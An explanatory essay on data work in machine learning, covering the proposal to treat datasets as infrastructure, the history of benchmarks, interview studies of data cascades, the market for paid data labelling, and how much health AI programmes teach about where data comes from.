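# Treating data as basic infrastructure in machine-learning teaching and publishing

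## The proposal to treat data as infrastructure

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a speech recogniser, an engineer gives a program many recordings with their transcripts, rather than writing rules for turning sound into words. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its output is close to the transcripts, and the result is called a model. The collection of examples is a dataset, and the examples a model learns from are its training data. People make every dataset. Somebody decides what to collect, somebody else labels it, and afterwards the collection needs cleaning, description and repair. This labour is called data work.

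In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) proposed that researchers treat data as the "first-class infrastructure" of machine learning. All eight authors worked at Google, but they addressed this part of their argument to academia. They wanted universities to teach students about data, conferences to reward papers about data, and researchers to question a dataset before relying on it. Their reasons concern how the field measures progress and how its members get jobs.

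### Benchmarks and papers

A model can do well on its training data by memorising it, so researchers hold some examples back as a test set and count how many the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a task and a scoring rule, which different teams use to compare their models. Moritz Hardt summarises the method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: researchers split the data, use the training part however they like, rank their models on the test part, and compete.

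TIMIT, a speech dataset, is one of the oldest benchmarks still in the textbooks. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount its history in the textbook chapter *Datasets*. In the mid-1980s, sponsors had grown wary of artificial intelligence because it had delivered less than promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the American military research agency DARPA, responded with stricter evaluation. He enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create and curate shared speech datasets, and he judged his programme's success by scores on them. TIMIT contains about five hours of speech, with ten sentences from each of 630 people, and came divided into training and test sets. Researchers at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they eventually ran tests themselves every hour.

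Using the same test set matters because if each team gathered its own, differences between the datasets would hide the differences between the algorithms. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images, by a margin that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan equate with about five years of progress. The scores fell because the new images came from a slightly different mix.

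A good score then has to be published, which in machine learning means in a conference paper. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) describes acceptance at a top conference as the signal that decides hiring, tenure, awards and funding, and adds that committees rely on acceptances being scarce. NeurIPS, the largest of these conferences, drew 13,307 people in 2024. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that output in AI had doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers per faculty member a year, over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. The paper counts a professor who works in several areas as a fraction in each.

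People under that pressure have reason to choose work that reviewers like. Benjamin Heinzerling, a language-processing researcher, wrote in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019) that a record score on a common dataset all but guarantees acceptance and the citations that follow. Improving a model is also quickly satisfying, because researchers can see the score rise as they work. A dataset paper, whose main contribution is a dataset or a study of one, has no record to break, and its reward comes later, if at all.

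### Two senses of infrastructure

Hutchinson and colleagues posted their paper in October 2020 and presented it the following March at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They begin by complaining about a lack of accountability, since engineers use and pass on datasets with little idea of who made the decisions behind them or why. One of their examples is predictive policing. A study found that the records behind such systems in the United States reflected racially discriminatory and corrupt police work, which a model trained on them can reproduce. They then ask what kind of thing a dataset is and why datasets so often have problems, and they think both questions have the same answer.

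A dataset is first of all infrastructure in the engineering sense. Technical systems need it to work, many users share it and connect to it through standard interfaces, and most of its value lies in what others build on it. Models depend so closely on their training data that people speak of the two almost interchangeably and infer a bias in one from a bias in the other.

The other sense comes from infrastructure studies, a branch of social research that looks at how classification schemes and similar systems shape what people can see and know. A dataset does this for its users. TIMIT is an example, though Hutchinson and colleagues do not discuss it. Its makers sorted American speech into eight dialect groups, including "Army Brat" for people who had moved around. Most of the speakers were employees of the electronics firm Texas Instruments, and of the 630 speakers, 578 were white and 26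 were Black. The makers also recorded people with foreign accents or marked speech and hearing abnormalities, but left them off the published disc. An error rate reported on TIMIT applied to that version of American English, whether or not the researcher had looked at the list of speakers.

People also don't notice infrastructure until it breaks, and most of the argument rests on this property. Hutchinson and colleagues compare data work with the networks, data centres and testing tools behind a commercial website, which get the blame when they fail. A company can measure its product in clicks and views, but it has no such easy measure for an improvement to the infrastructure underneath.

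### The vicious circle

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this worse through what they call a vicious circle. A benchmark becomes more useful as more people use it, because each new result adds a comparison. (They borrow the phrase "comedy of the commons" for this, in contrast to the tragedy of the commons, in which use ruins a shared resource.) The dataset has to stay the same for the comparisons to be fair, so any difference between two scores must come from the algorithms, and researchers explain and document those. The dataset seems to need no explanation because it is the same for everyone. Its makers get little credit and document little of their work, which makes the work look as if it took little skill. The dataset's standing then drops further, which leaves less reason to document the next one.

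MNIST fits the description. This set of handwritten digits, which its creators derived from an older NIST collection, served for two decades as the standard first test of an image classifier. The paper that introduced it received more than 30,000 citations, but the exact procedure for producing the dataset was lost. In 2019, two researchers had to reconstruct the procedure by matching images in the two collections.

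TIMIT does not fit this circle, since it was a benchmark from the start and was thoroughly documented. This may be because a government agency commissioned it and a standards institute curated it, so somebody other than its users wanted the documentation. If so, the circle describes what happens to benchmarks that nobody is responsible for, which is a narrower claim than Hutchinson and colleagues make. They do not measure either half of the circle. It is easy to believe that low standing leads to thin documentation, since careful data work is often unpaid and added to a full workload. The claim that thin documentation lowers standing further is supported only by its plausibility.

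Hardt raises a different difficulty. He accepts the usual complaints against benchmarks, including the ethical ones, but points out that benchmarks worked anyway. On the rebuilt image tests, models scored lower but their ranking stayed largely the same. Another group built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble the ImageNet benchmark only in size, and trained the main image models on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this evidence, researchers could neglect a dataset for years and still use it to learn which of two methods was better, which was their main aim.

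That defence has weakened since the 2010s. Developers now train language models on huge crawls of the web, and testers do not know what a given model's training data contains. A worse model may score higher because that data included similar questions. Hardt concludes that this threatens even the rankings, which used to be reliable. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

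### The three requests and their evidence

The paper makes its requests to academia in a single sentence. It says that "data should be critical to the ML curriculum", that "papers about data should be recognized and rewarded in ML fora", and that researchers should ensure data is "interrogated rather than taken for granted". It later compares leaving dataset development out of a machine-learning education to not teaching programmers about data structures, and calls for a distinct subfield with its own theory, conferences and prizes.

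The case for these changes depends on the claim that the field has neglected data, and the citations support that claim less well than its confident wording suggests. The proposal states that the main textbooks give data little or no space and that nobody recognises it as a specialisation, citing *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019). That paper does argue for a new specialisation. It compares machine learning with archives, where full-time curators work from a written mission statement and several people review what goes in, and it calls such layers of review unheard of in machine learning. But it does not include a survey of textbooks.

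The source for the claim that dataset papers rarely get past reviewers at leading venues is a journal version of Heinzerling's essay. Heinzerling describes reviewers rejecting a paper because it "only introduces a new dataset", but he calls the observation anecdotal and had no acceptance rates to compare. A third claim, that machine-learning data has no version control, institutional repositories or permanent identifiers, has no citation and is too sweeping. The University of California, Irvine, has run a public repository since 1987 that grew to more than 500 datasets, and TIMIT had a prototype in 1988 and an improved release in 1990. The claim may still be fair as a description of common practice. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) surveyed the literature on datasets in *Data and its (dis)contents* and found that the field had yet to develop the data management practices of medicine or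 the social sciences. They note that researchers regularly hand out face images without even a request form.

### Five stages, five documents

To break the circle, Hutchinson and colleagues also propose documenting a dataset while making it. This fourth change takes up most of their paper. They take the method from software engineering, where a project passes through recognised stages and each stage produces a document with a named owner. The stages form a loop because a team may return to its requirements after testing, and because the world the data describes keeps changing.

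| Stage | What happens | Document | What the document should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | The team consults the people with a stake and settles what data the purpose needs | Requirements specification | Who needs this data, for which uses, and within what limits? |
| Design | Researchers and subject experts work out how to meet the requirements | Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What trade-offs and assumptions does the plan involve? |
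| Implementation | Staff and labellers build the dataset | Implementation diary | Why did they do it this way, and what went differently from the plan? |
| Testing | Testers evaluate the data and decide whether anyone should use it | Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? |
| Maintenance | An owner keeps the dataset in order | Maintenance plan | How will the owner find and fix errors and stale data? |

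The proposal carefully separates requirements from design. In programming, a requirement might be that a function return a sorted list, while the choice of sorting method is part of the design. With data, people tend to start collecting before they have agreed on what they need, or they bend the requirements to fit a dataset they already own. The later documents all depend on the first, which states the requirements. A tester can only pass or fail a dataset against stated requirements, and a maintainer can only tell that a dataset is out of date if someone wrote down what it was supposed to represent. Testing also includes an adversarial test, in which the tester acts as an attacker and looks for leaks of private information or correlations that match a stereotype. The diary, another of the five documents, works like the comments in a program's code, recording the reasons for decisions that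 the finished files do not reveal.

The speech dataset TIMIT shows what the requirements stage adds to ordinary documentation. Its makers recorded the speakers' sex, race and dialect, so anyone could see that few were Black, yet early speech recognisers still had marked racial biases. A requirement that the speakers resemble the country's population would have given a tester grounds to reject the dataset.

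Hutchinson and colleagues think engineers should treat all data, new or old, as "guilty until proven innocent". The phrase comes from Irfan Alvi's list of recommendations about engineering models, the simplified representations engineers use to try out a design before they build it. Hutchinson and colleagues keep the list but replace the word "model" with "dataset". In their view, a dataset is also a simplified representation and deserves the suspicion a careful engineer has for a calculation that leaves things out.

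Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had already shown what the presumption of guilt can reveal. As Heinzerling recounts, they tested BERT, a language model from Google, on a dataset of short arguments. Each item gave a claim and a reason and asked which of two background statements made the argument hold. Guessing would get half of the items right, the best earlier model of its kind had reached 71 percent, and BERT reached 77. Niven and Kao distrusted this result, so they removed the claim and the reason, without which it was impossible to reason about the answer. BERT still got 71 percent, because words such as "not" in the background statements indicated the right option. When they rebuilt the dataset so that these cues no longer helped, the score fell to chance, and they advised readers to discard the original results.

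Here the ranking of models was as worthless as the scores, because the better model was the one that had found the cues. Niven and Kao also needed no documents from the dataset's creators. Any researcher with a copy of a dataset can start questioning it, so this is the easiest of the requests to act on. To make such questioning routine, Heinzerling suggests that every new dataset spend a period in "public beta". During that period, researchers would claim success only on the dataset, not on the ability it is meant to test. They would also scramble words, hide parts of the input and assign random labels to see whether the scores drop as they should.

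### Who pays for upkeep

The analogy with software infrastructure is weakest on funding. A company whose data centre fails loses customers, so it pays engineers to keep the machines running even if the work brings them little recognition. The five documents presuppose such an employer, since each needs an owner with time to write it and the maintenance plan lists a funder among its key roles. A dataset from a university laboratory may have neither an owner nor a funder once the doctoral student who built it has left.

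Hutchinson and colleagues call this problem a "maintenance budget gap". They argue that funders pay for new infrastructure more readily than for upkeep, and that volunteers will not make up the difference because maintenance is among the least popular jobs in software. Their rule is that anyone who can neither maintain a dataset nor accept the risks of neglecting it should not create it. Taken literally, this would stop many students from releasing data. They also recommend storing research data in institutional repositories such as Harvard's Dataverse, which would help with part of the problem.

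Maintaining a dataset requires storage (hosting and working links) and labour, such as correcting wrong labels and repairing code that no longer runs. A repository takes over the storage, but *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) shows how much work remains. That work stays with the dataset's creators, who graduate, change subject or reach the end of a grant. Researchers then gather around the few datasets with an institution behind them, even where others would suit the research better, so the lack of upkeep also influences which problems the field studies.

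A wealthy owner does not guarantee that infrastructure will last, either. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, decided to close Perspective API, a free service that rated how toxic text was and that researchers had come to use as a measuring instrument. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) calls for a successor funded by several institutions, so that losing one would slow the work but not end it, though it says no durable model for such funding exists. Grants run out before the need for maintenance does, and such an instrument has to be checked again whenever the language changes.

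Libraries have gone further with shared funding than machine learning has. Jo and Gebru point to library consortia, whose members split costs and avoid duplicate collections; an international coalition of them counted over 170 members in 2003. Consortia have also drawn complaints about bureaucracy and about richer members getting their way. Jo and Gebru add that machine learning faces an obstacle libraries did not, because technology companies make money from their data and may not want to share it. In speech recognition, the large companies have moved to training on private collections since TIMIT, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that no major open benchmark remains that could support a competitive model.

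Data also differs from software in how it is maintained. A programmer who fixes a fault in a shared library can usually release the new version and expect users to welcome it. Correcting a benchmark means old scores can no longer be compared with new ones, so users have a reason to resist the correction. Withdrawing a dataset is harder still. Duke University's DukeMTMC, a dataset of surveillance video of people on campus who had not consented, was taken offline in June 2019, but Paullada and colleagues report that copies and derivatives continued to circulate and be used. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once it has been shared. A maintenance plan can bind the dataset's owner, but it has little effect on people who downloaded the files years ago.

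### From recognition to better data

Datasets might not improve even if universities and conferences adopted the whole proposal. Hutchinson and colleagues say that the costs and benefits of data documentation need more empirical evaluation, and that visibility is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Somebody still has to read the documents, ask questions and impose consequences, and the paper deals only with supplying the information. They offer no evidence that changes to rewards and teaching would improve data quality. They argue that data work has poor results because it is undervalued, and infer that valuing it more would improve those results.

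Heinzerling writes that better odds of acceptance would bring more datasets and "(hopefully) better" ones, and the "hopefully" marks a gap in the inference. One would expect more datasets, since people will write dataset papers if those papers count towards a job. But the quality of the datasets depends on what reviewers check, and a reviewer can judge a description of a dataset far more quickly than the dataset itself. Chen and colleagues document a pressure to publish, which they blame for the chasing of record scores and for selective statistics. That pressure would also affect people who make datasets, and there is no obvious reason why data collection should escape similar haste.

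Teaching affects datasets even less directly, because a student has to learn something about data, remember it in a later job, and have an employer or supervisor who allows time for it. Paullada and colleagues mention one promising classroom experiment, by Yim Register and Amy Ko, in which students collected data about themselves and ran it through a machine-learning system. The students gained technical literacy that they could use to speak up for themselves when such systems affect them. That result is worthwhile, but the experiment did not test whether the students would go on to build better datasets than other people.

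## What 53 practitioners said about data work and their training

Hutchinson and colleagues had little evidence that machine learning neglects data, but another group at Google was collecting some in the months before they posted their proposal. Between May and July 2020, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build machine-learning systems, and they reported the results in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). They asked where each team's data came from, how the team judged its quality, who was responsible for it, and what employers and clients rewarded.

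The interviews lasted about 75 minutes each and took place remotely because of the pandemic. Twenty-three participants worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa, including ten in Nigeria. More than half worked at startups, and nine were academics. All worked in what the researchers call high-stakes domains, where a wrong prediction can hurt somebody. The largest groups were health, with 19 people, and food and farming, with ten. Others worked on loans, landslides, road safety and wildlife.

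These fields seldom have a dataset ready to use. Websites routinely record clicks, but nobody records how far villagers walk to fetch water.

### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues define a data cascade as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Cascades leave technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. A wrong label that somebody corrects the next morning is only an error, but an uncorrected one becomes a cascade if the team trains a model on it, a hospital starts using the model, and the team then has to work out why the predictions are wrong, collect the data again and regain the doctors' trust.

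Of the 53 participants, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project. Most cascades began while a team was defining or collecting its data and were discovered much later. In the meantime, teams tracked model accuracy because they had no comparable measure for the data. The slowest cascades took two to three years to appear.

The researchers sorted the cascades into four types. One person could report several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

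| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical-world brittleness | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Missing domain expertise | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% | A model learns from an insurer's past decisions, 10 to 15 percent of them wrong |
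| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% | Collaborators change a data format, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

The regional groups are small, though the differences between them look large. Only eight people make up the 57.1 percent of African participants, and two make up the 12.5 percent of Americans. The differences do fit with where participants got their data. Those in the United States mostly started from existing satellite, sensor or public data. Most of those in India and Africa collected their own through clinics, farms and patrols, so they depended on many people who already had another job.

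### The poaching model

One participant in India worked on a model that predicted where poachers would strike, so that patrols could go there first. After the team released it, the patrollers disputed the locations it picked. The team talked to them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data.

Ordinary testing could not have caught this because the attacks in the test set come from the same records as the training data. The model can score very well even if those records cover only a small part of what happens in the forest, since the test leaves out attacks that nobody recorded.

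The patrollers were already short of people, and Sambasivan and colleagues warn that following the predictions could have led them to patrol some areas too heavily and leave others open to poachers. The paper does not report that this happened. To repair their datasets, wildlife teams had to go back for facts they had never recorded, such as whether a person in the area was a villager, a wildlife worker or a poacher, whether the land was farm or forest, and where the water was. A patroller could probably have listed these at the start, but in most projects the people who knew the subject only collected data or joined after the model had failed.

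In the eye-disease cases, by contrast, the training data was too clean. Models trained on spotless images scored well, but in use they missed the disease when an image had small specks of dust on it. A participant in West Africa described what happens when a sick person is told they are healthy: "you leave this person to go blind." A few teams deliberately added noisy images to their training data. One developer in India remarked that this improves the model even though it lowers the quality of the dataset, so "quality" has to mean more than how clean the data is.

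Sambasivan and colleagues think that most cascades were avoidable. The teams with the fewest ran their models often, worked closely with subject experts, kept clear documentation and monitored incoming data. One aquaculture team collecting data in a Nordic ocean took such detailed notes that a recorded lunch break later helped it diagnose a fault and save much of the dataset. This is only weak support for the documents that Hutchinson and colleagues proposed, because a team with time to take such detailed notes probably has other advantages too.

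### Prestige, pay and preparation

The paper's title comes from a participant who worked on healthcare in India. Participants said that publishing new models was the way to get jobs and research residencies. Care for data is hard to track, so it helped their careers much less. Commercial pressure also discouraged data work, because clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for collection and labelling. Some developers responded by tuning a model to look good in the demonstration.

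The 32.1 percent for "conflicting rewards" in the table refers mainly to a mismatch between the rewards for developers and those for the people who gathered data for them. Nurses, patrollers and farmers had to enter data on top of their normal work, often without adequate extra pay, and some field workers invented data. A startup founder recalled a community health worker in India who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether the records were good or bad, and eventually stopped making the effort.

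Higher pay did not reliably solve the problem. In a few projects, generous payments led collectors to gather too many examples of some kinds, which skewed the dataset. One researcher had more success by showing collectors live indicators of the quality of their entries. None of the collectors publish at machine-learning conferences, so a prize for dataset papers would help them only if the developers shared some of the benefit.

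Participants also said their courses had used small, clean toy datasets, such as the census data in the University of California, Irvine, repository or files from the competition site Kaggle. At work, 74 percent had to collect data from scratch. Many admitted they were unprepared for this, and some gave up projects as a result. "In real life, we never see clean data," said one who worked on healthcare in West Africa. Nobody had taught them to design data collection, train labellers or write labelling instructions. Most participants in India and Africa had taught themselves AI after a computer science degree, so these complaints are not all about universities.

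*Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a summary for Google's research blog, proposes remedies including conference tracks that welcome empirical work on data, and employers who reward staff for collecting, labelling and maintaining it. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for similar changes. The interviews explain why participants might want them, but nobody in the study had tried them and measured the result.

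### How much weight the percentages bear

The researchers used purposive sampling, which means choosing people who fit the study, and snowball sampling, in which one contact leads to the next. They recruited through developer communities, mailing lists and personal contacts. The 92 percent therefore describes these 53 people and is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole, although the abstract's phrase "92% prevalence" is easy to read that way.

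The figures also depend on judgement, since another reader might draw the line between a cascade and a routine setback elsewhere. Two researchers read the transcripts, developed categories and refined them in discussion with the rest of the team. They did not check inter-rater reliability (whether people coding the same transcript separately would reach the same answer) because they saw the codes as part of their process, not its product. That is a common position in interpretive research, but these percentages come directly from the coding, and the paper reports them to a decimal place.

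The findings also rest entirely on self-report, because travel restrictions kept the researchers from watching anyone work. The researchers asked interviewees directly about data quality, its later effects and incentives. The statements about prestige and courses have no percentages. Sambasivan and colleagues cite Heinzerling on the low standing of dataset papers, as do Hutchinson and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

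The individual stories are more reliable than the totals. A participant could be wrong about why a project failed, but it is hard to see why so many would invent moved cameras, missing records and unpaid data entry. The weakest claim is that the low prestige of data work causes cascades. Showing this would require comparing teams that reward data work with similar teams that do not.

### Interviews and surveys since 2024

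The closest recent counterpart is Wang and Groth's *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), which reports interviews conducted between April and December 2025 with 14 practitioners in the European Union. Participants called data quality work invisible and said that performance reviews and project schedules rarely took account of it. One engineer's team drew diagrams of its data's origins only "when something goes wrong". Another participant spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. This was again a convenience sample. The study was about data quality that the law requires, and four of the 14 participants were legal and compliance staff at audit firms, so some of the frustration may be with regulation rather than with data.

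*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. Recruitment, by snowball sampling, began in November 2024. From a list of data problems, 43 percent chose missing critical values and 41 percent chose a lack of documentation. The effect on model performance motivated 68 percent to deal with data problems, by their own account. These practitioners do value data, but for its effect on the model's score, so the model may still get the credit.

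Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, offer a different explanation for cascades. They interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026, nine of whom worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. One participant analysed records of vehicle crashes. The worst crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which the participant said includes 95 percent of the fatal accidents. The dataset has the same fault as the poaching records, but neglect didn't cause it.

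Gopinath and colleagues found that defects spread even in organisations with mature data practices. Each team looked after its own source, model or check, and nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. If they are right, more prestige for data work would prevent only some cascades. Preventing the rest would require someone with authority over the whole process, or better ways of tracing a model's behaviour back to its data. The study did not examine whether prestige or training made a difference, so it does not show how many cascades are of each kind.

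### What companies now pay for data

Sambasivan and colleagues called data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI". The companies that build the largest language models no longer undervalue it financially. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. A computer can check automatically whether code runs, and a model can improve by trial and error against that check. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write model answers and detailed criteria for marking them.

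Mercor, an American company founded in 2023 as a hiring platform, is one of the suppliers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) reports its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, citing figures that the technology news site The Information took from a financial document. That was up 70 percent on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Revenue is a better guide than valuation to what Mercor's customers spend, because the valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Scale AI, Surge AI and others sell similar services.

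The cost of filtering, or choosing what to keep from a large collection, is harder to estimate because companies do much of it with their own staff. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people who worked on data for Google's language models. Google had whole teams for sourcing and cleaning data, and all ten participants named data quality as their main challenge and priority. Yet they all checked it by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One would read the first ten and perhaps a few from the middle. A model developer assumed that the data team had "fixed everything" and looked at the training data only if the model behaved oddly.

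Automated checks can check more labels than people can, but they miss some kinds of error. One engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues trains a model on labelled driving data, runs it over the same data, and sends back for relabelling the examples where its error is unusually high. This catches many wrong labels that people wouldn't have had time to find, but it misses consistent labelling mistakes because the model learns them too.

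So the leading developers value data highly, even if their methods of checking it are sometimes crude. Money for data doesn't necessarily reach a startup in Nigeria that needs pictures of diseased crops, since Mercor's revenue comes overwhelmingly from developers of foundation models. It also doesn't reach most of the people whose writing the models are trained on. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that fair payment for that writing would make data the largest cost of a language model. It adds that even a company willing to pay would struggle to decide whom to pay and how, partly because the web lacks reliable records of authorship.

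### Who gets the money and the credit

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. It says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If both figures cover the same months, the average contractor earned a little over $500 a week.

That average covers very different jobs. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys. But nobody guarantees the hours, so an hourly rate is a poor guide to a year's income. The feature in 凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, a pseudonym, who turned to Mercor after AI had automated much of her content marketing work. An advertisement had promised at least $45 an hour. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. She had been saving for the deposit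 on a flat. Managers never told her whose AI she was training, only that it belonged to "the client".

Even a minimum wage is uncommon at the bottom of the market. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites 2025 ratings by Fairwork, a project that assesses working conditions on digital platforms, in which only four of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum. The researchers also spent eight months with Tattle, an Indian civic-technology organisation that tries to treat its data workers as experts. Tattle brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write prompts about hate and sexual crimes for a test of chatbot safety in Hindi. It struggled to decide what counted as a just payment above the minimum wage and what rights contributors should have over the finished dataset. Funders also found fair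 pay too expensive.

Commercial clients usually keep their datasets private, so the people who write them cannot be cited for the work, however well they are paid. In research, where credit is supposed to make up for low pay, data workers often get neither. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who work on languages with little available data. More than 67 percent had at least once gone without proper credit, defined as payment for labelling or authorship for a substantial contribution. Some had joined because they were led to expect a professional benefit that never came. Researchers who build datasets for a living have made the same complaint. One of them, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research".

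## How much about data is taught in courses and textbooks

The practitioners whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed remembered courses built on small, clean datasets, but their memories do not show what universities teach in general or what they teach now. Finding that out requires reading the curricula, which few researchers have done. The most direct attempt, *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education Programs* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, October 2026), reported on 36 programmes at American universities. About four in five covered ethics, but only about one in five covered how health data is produced or what its limits are.

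### Cleaning, managing and questioning data

A course can spend weeks on data without teaching students to question it. The Adult dataset, for example, is a table of nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 American census. It gives 14 facts about each person, and students usually use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In a lesson on cleaning, they would deal with missing values and convert the categories into a form their program can read. In a lesson on management, they would store the table, track its versions and record where it came from. They could do all of this well without ever asking why the cut-off is $50,000.

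The cut-off matters a great deal because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Datasets*, almost everyone the table lists as Black falls below it, and so does almost every woman. A standard model is right about 85 percent of the time overall, but 91 percent for Black people and nearly 93 percent for women. It can score well for both by nearly always guessing "below", yet someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that it serves these groups unusually well. Cleaning the table would not reveal the problem, which comes from a decision about what to predict. Students will find it only if they have learned to question a dataset that looks finished.

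The word "provenance" can refer to either managing data or questioning it. *Versioning, Provenance, and Reproducability*, a 2025 lecture in Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, sets students the goal of documenting where a system's data comes from and what depends on it. An engineer can use such records to find which file a faulty model learned from, but not to find who is missing from that file.

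Teaching material on how to question datasets does exist. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) is written for engineers and journalists, including readers who find machine learning intimidating. It covers the parts, types and lifecycle of datasets, and starts from the idea that a dataset is always tied to how people made it and use it.

### Thirty-six health AI programmes

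In health care, accurate records can still mislead. Giancotti and colleagues describe an algorithm that guided the care of millions of patients and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Its designers had used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, but because access to care was unequal, even error-free cost records were a poor measure of how ill people were.

The team looked for programmes between April and July 2026. They searched Google and earlier reviews, asked two AI assistants, Perplexity and Claude, for suggestions, and then checked every candidate against its university's web pages. They started with 43 entries, merged two duplicates and excluded five, including a general AI degree with no health content. The remaining 36 programmes came from 21 universities and ranged from single undergraduate courses to master's degrees.

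Two investigators separately read each programme's public documents, including syllabuses and course catalogues. They rated each programme at the highest level of data teaching for which they found explicit evidence. They judged courses by the content described, so a course could qualify without using the word "provenance".

| Highest level found | What the documents had to describe | Programmes | Share |
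|---|---|---|---|
| Structural provenance | The conditions that produce the data: who is represented or absent, and how clinical routine and record-keeping shape it | 6 | 16.7% |
| Dataset limitations only | Technical consequences, such as biased training data or missing values, without their origins | 2 | 5.6% |
| Data management only | Storage, standards, database design, privacy or quality checks | 3 | 8.3% |
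| None of these | | 25 | 69.4% |

The main result combines the top two rows, giving eight programmes, or 22.2 percent. The 8.3 percent is the share of programmes that advertise data management and nothing beyond it. Programmes in the rows above may also teach data management, so the total share that teach it may be higher. The levels also don't separate data cleaning from other topics, because missing values count as a limitation and quality checks count as management.

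Giancotti and colleagues repeated the calculation with other definitions. The share of programmes that advertise such teaching falls to 16.7 percent if only structural provenance counts, and rises to 30.6 percent if data management counts as well.

Each programme is worth 2.8 percentage points, so misjudging the web pages of five programmes could move the figure as far as switching from the narrowest definition to the broadest. Provenance was one of the two topics on which the investigators disagreed most often. They settled their differences by discussion but did not keep their original codes, so nobody can calculate how often they initially agreed.

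### What a course description leaves out

Universities write these pages partly to attract students, and the pages are an imperfect guide to what they teach. Giancotti and colleagues expect the real gaps to be, if anything, larger than the ones they found. They argue that marketing tends to overstate topics people value, and they gave credit for any public mention of ethics.

That argument is convincing for ethics but less so for provenance, which probably attracts few applicants. A lecturer might spend an hour on how nurses enter readings at the end of a shift but list the class as "electronic health records", leaving the investigators nothing to count. On the other hand, a listed topic might take up only ten minutes of the course. The real share could therefore be higher or lower than 22 percent.

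The coding rules also explain some of the gap between ethics, at 80.6 percent, and provenance, at 22.2 percent, though probably not all of it. A programme passed on ethics if its documents mentioned fairness, bias, privacy or compliance with regulations, but it passed on provenance only if they described particular content. A page that promised a class on "bias in AI" could therefore pass on ethics and fail on provenance, even if the class was entirely about patients missing from hospital records.

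None of the seven master's degrees or six executive or professional programmes reached the level of the main result. This is the most surprising finding, because a degree has far more room for the subject than a single course. The method may partly explain it, since a course's published plan can cover every week, while the page for a degree may give little more than course titles.

The search favoured programmes that are easy to find online, so the percentages describe only the 36 in the sample, not American health AI teaching as a whole. They are even weaker evidence about ordinary machine-learning degrees, which the team did not examine.

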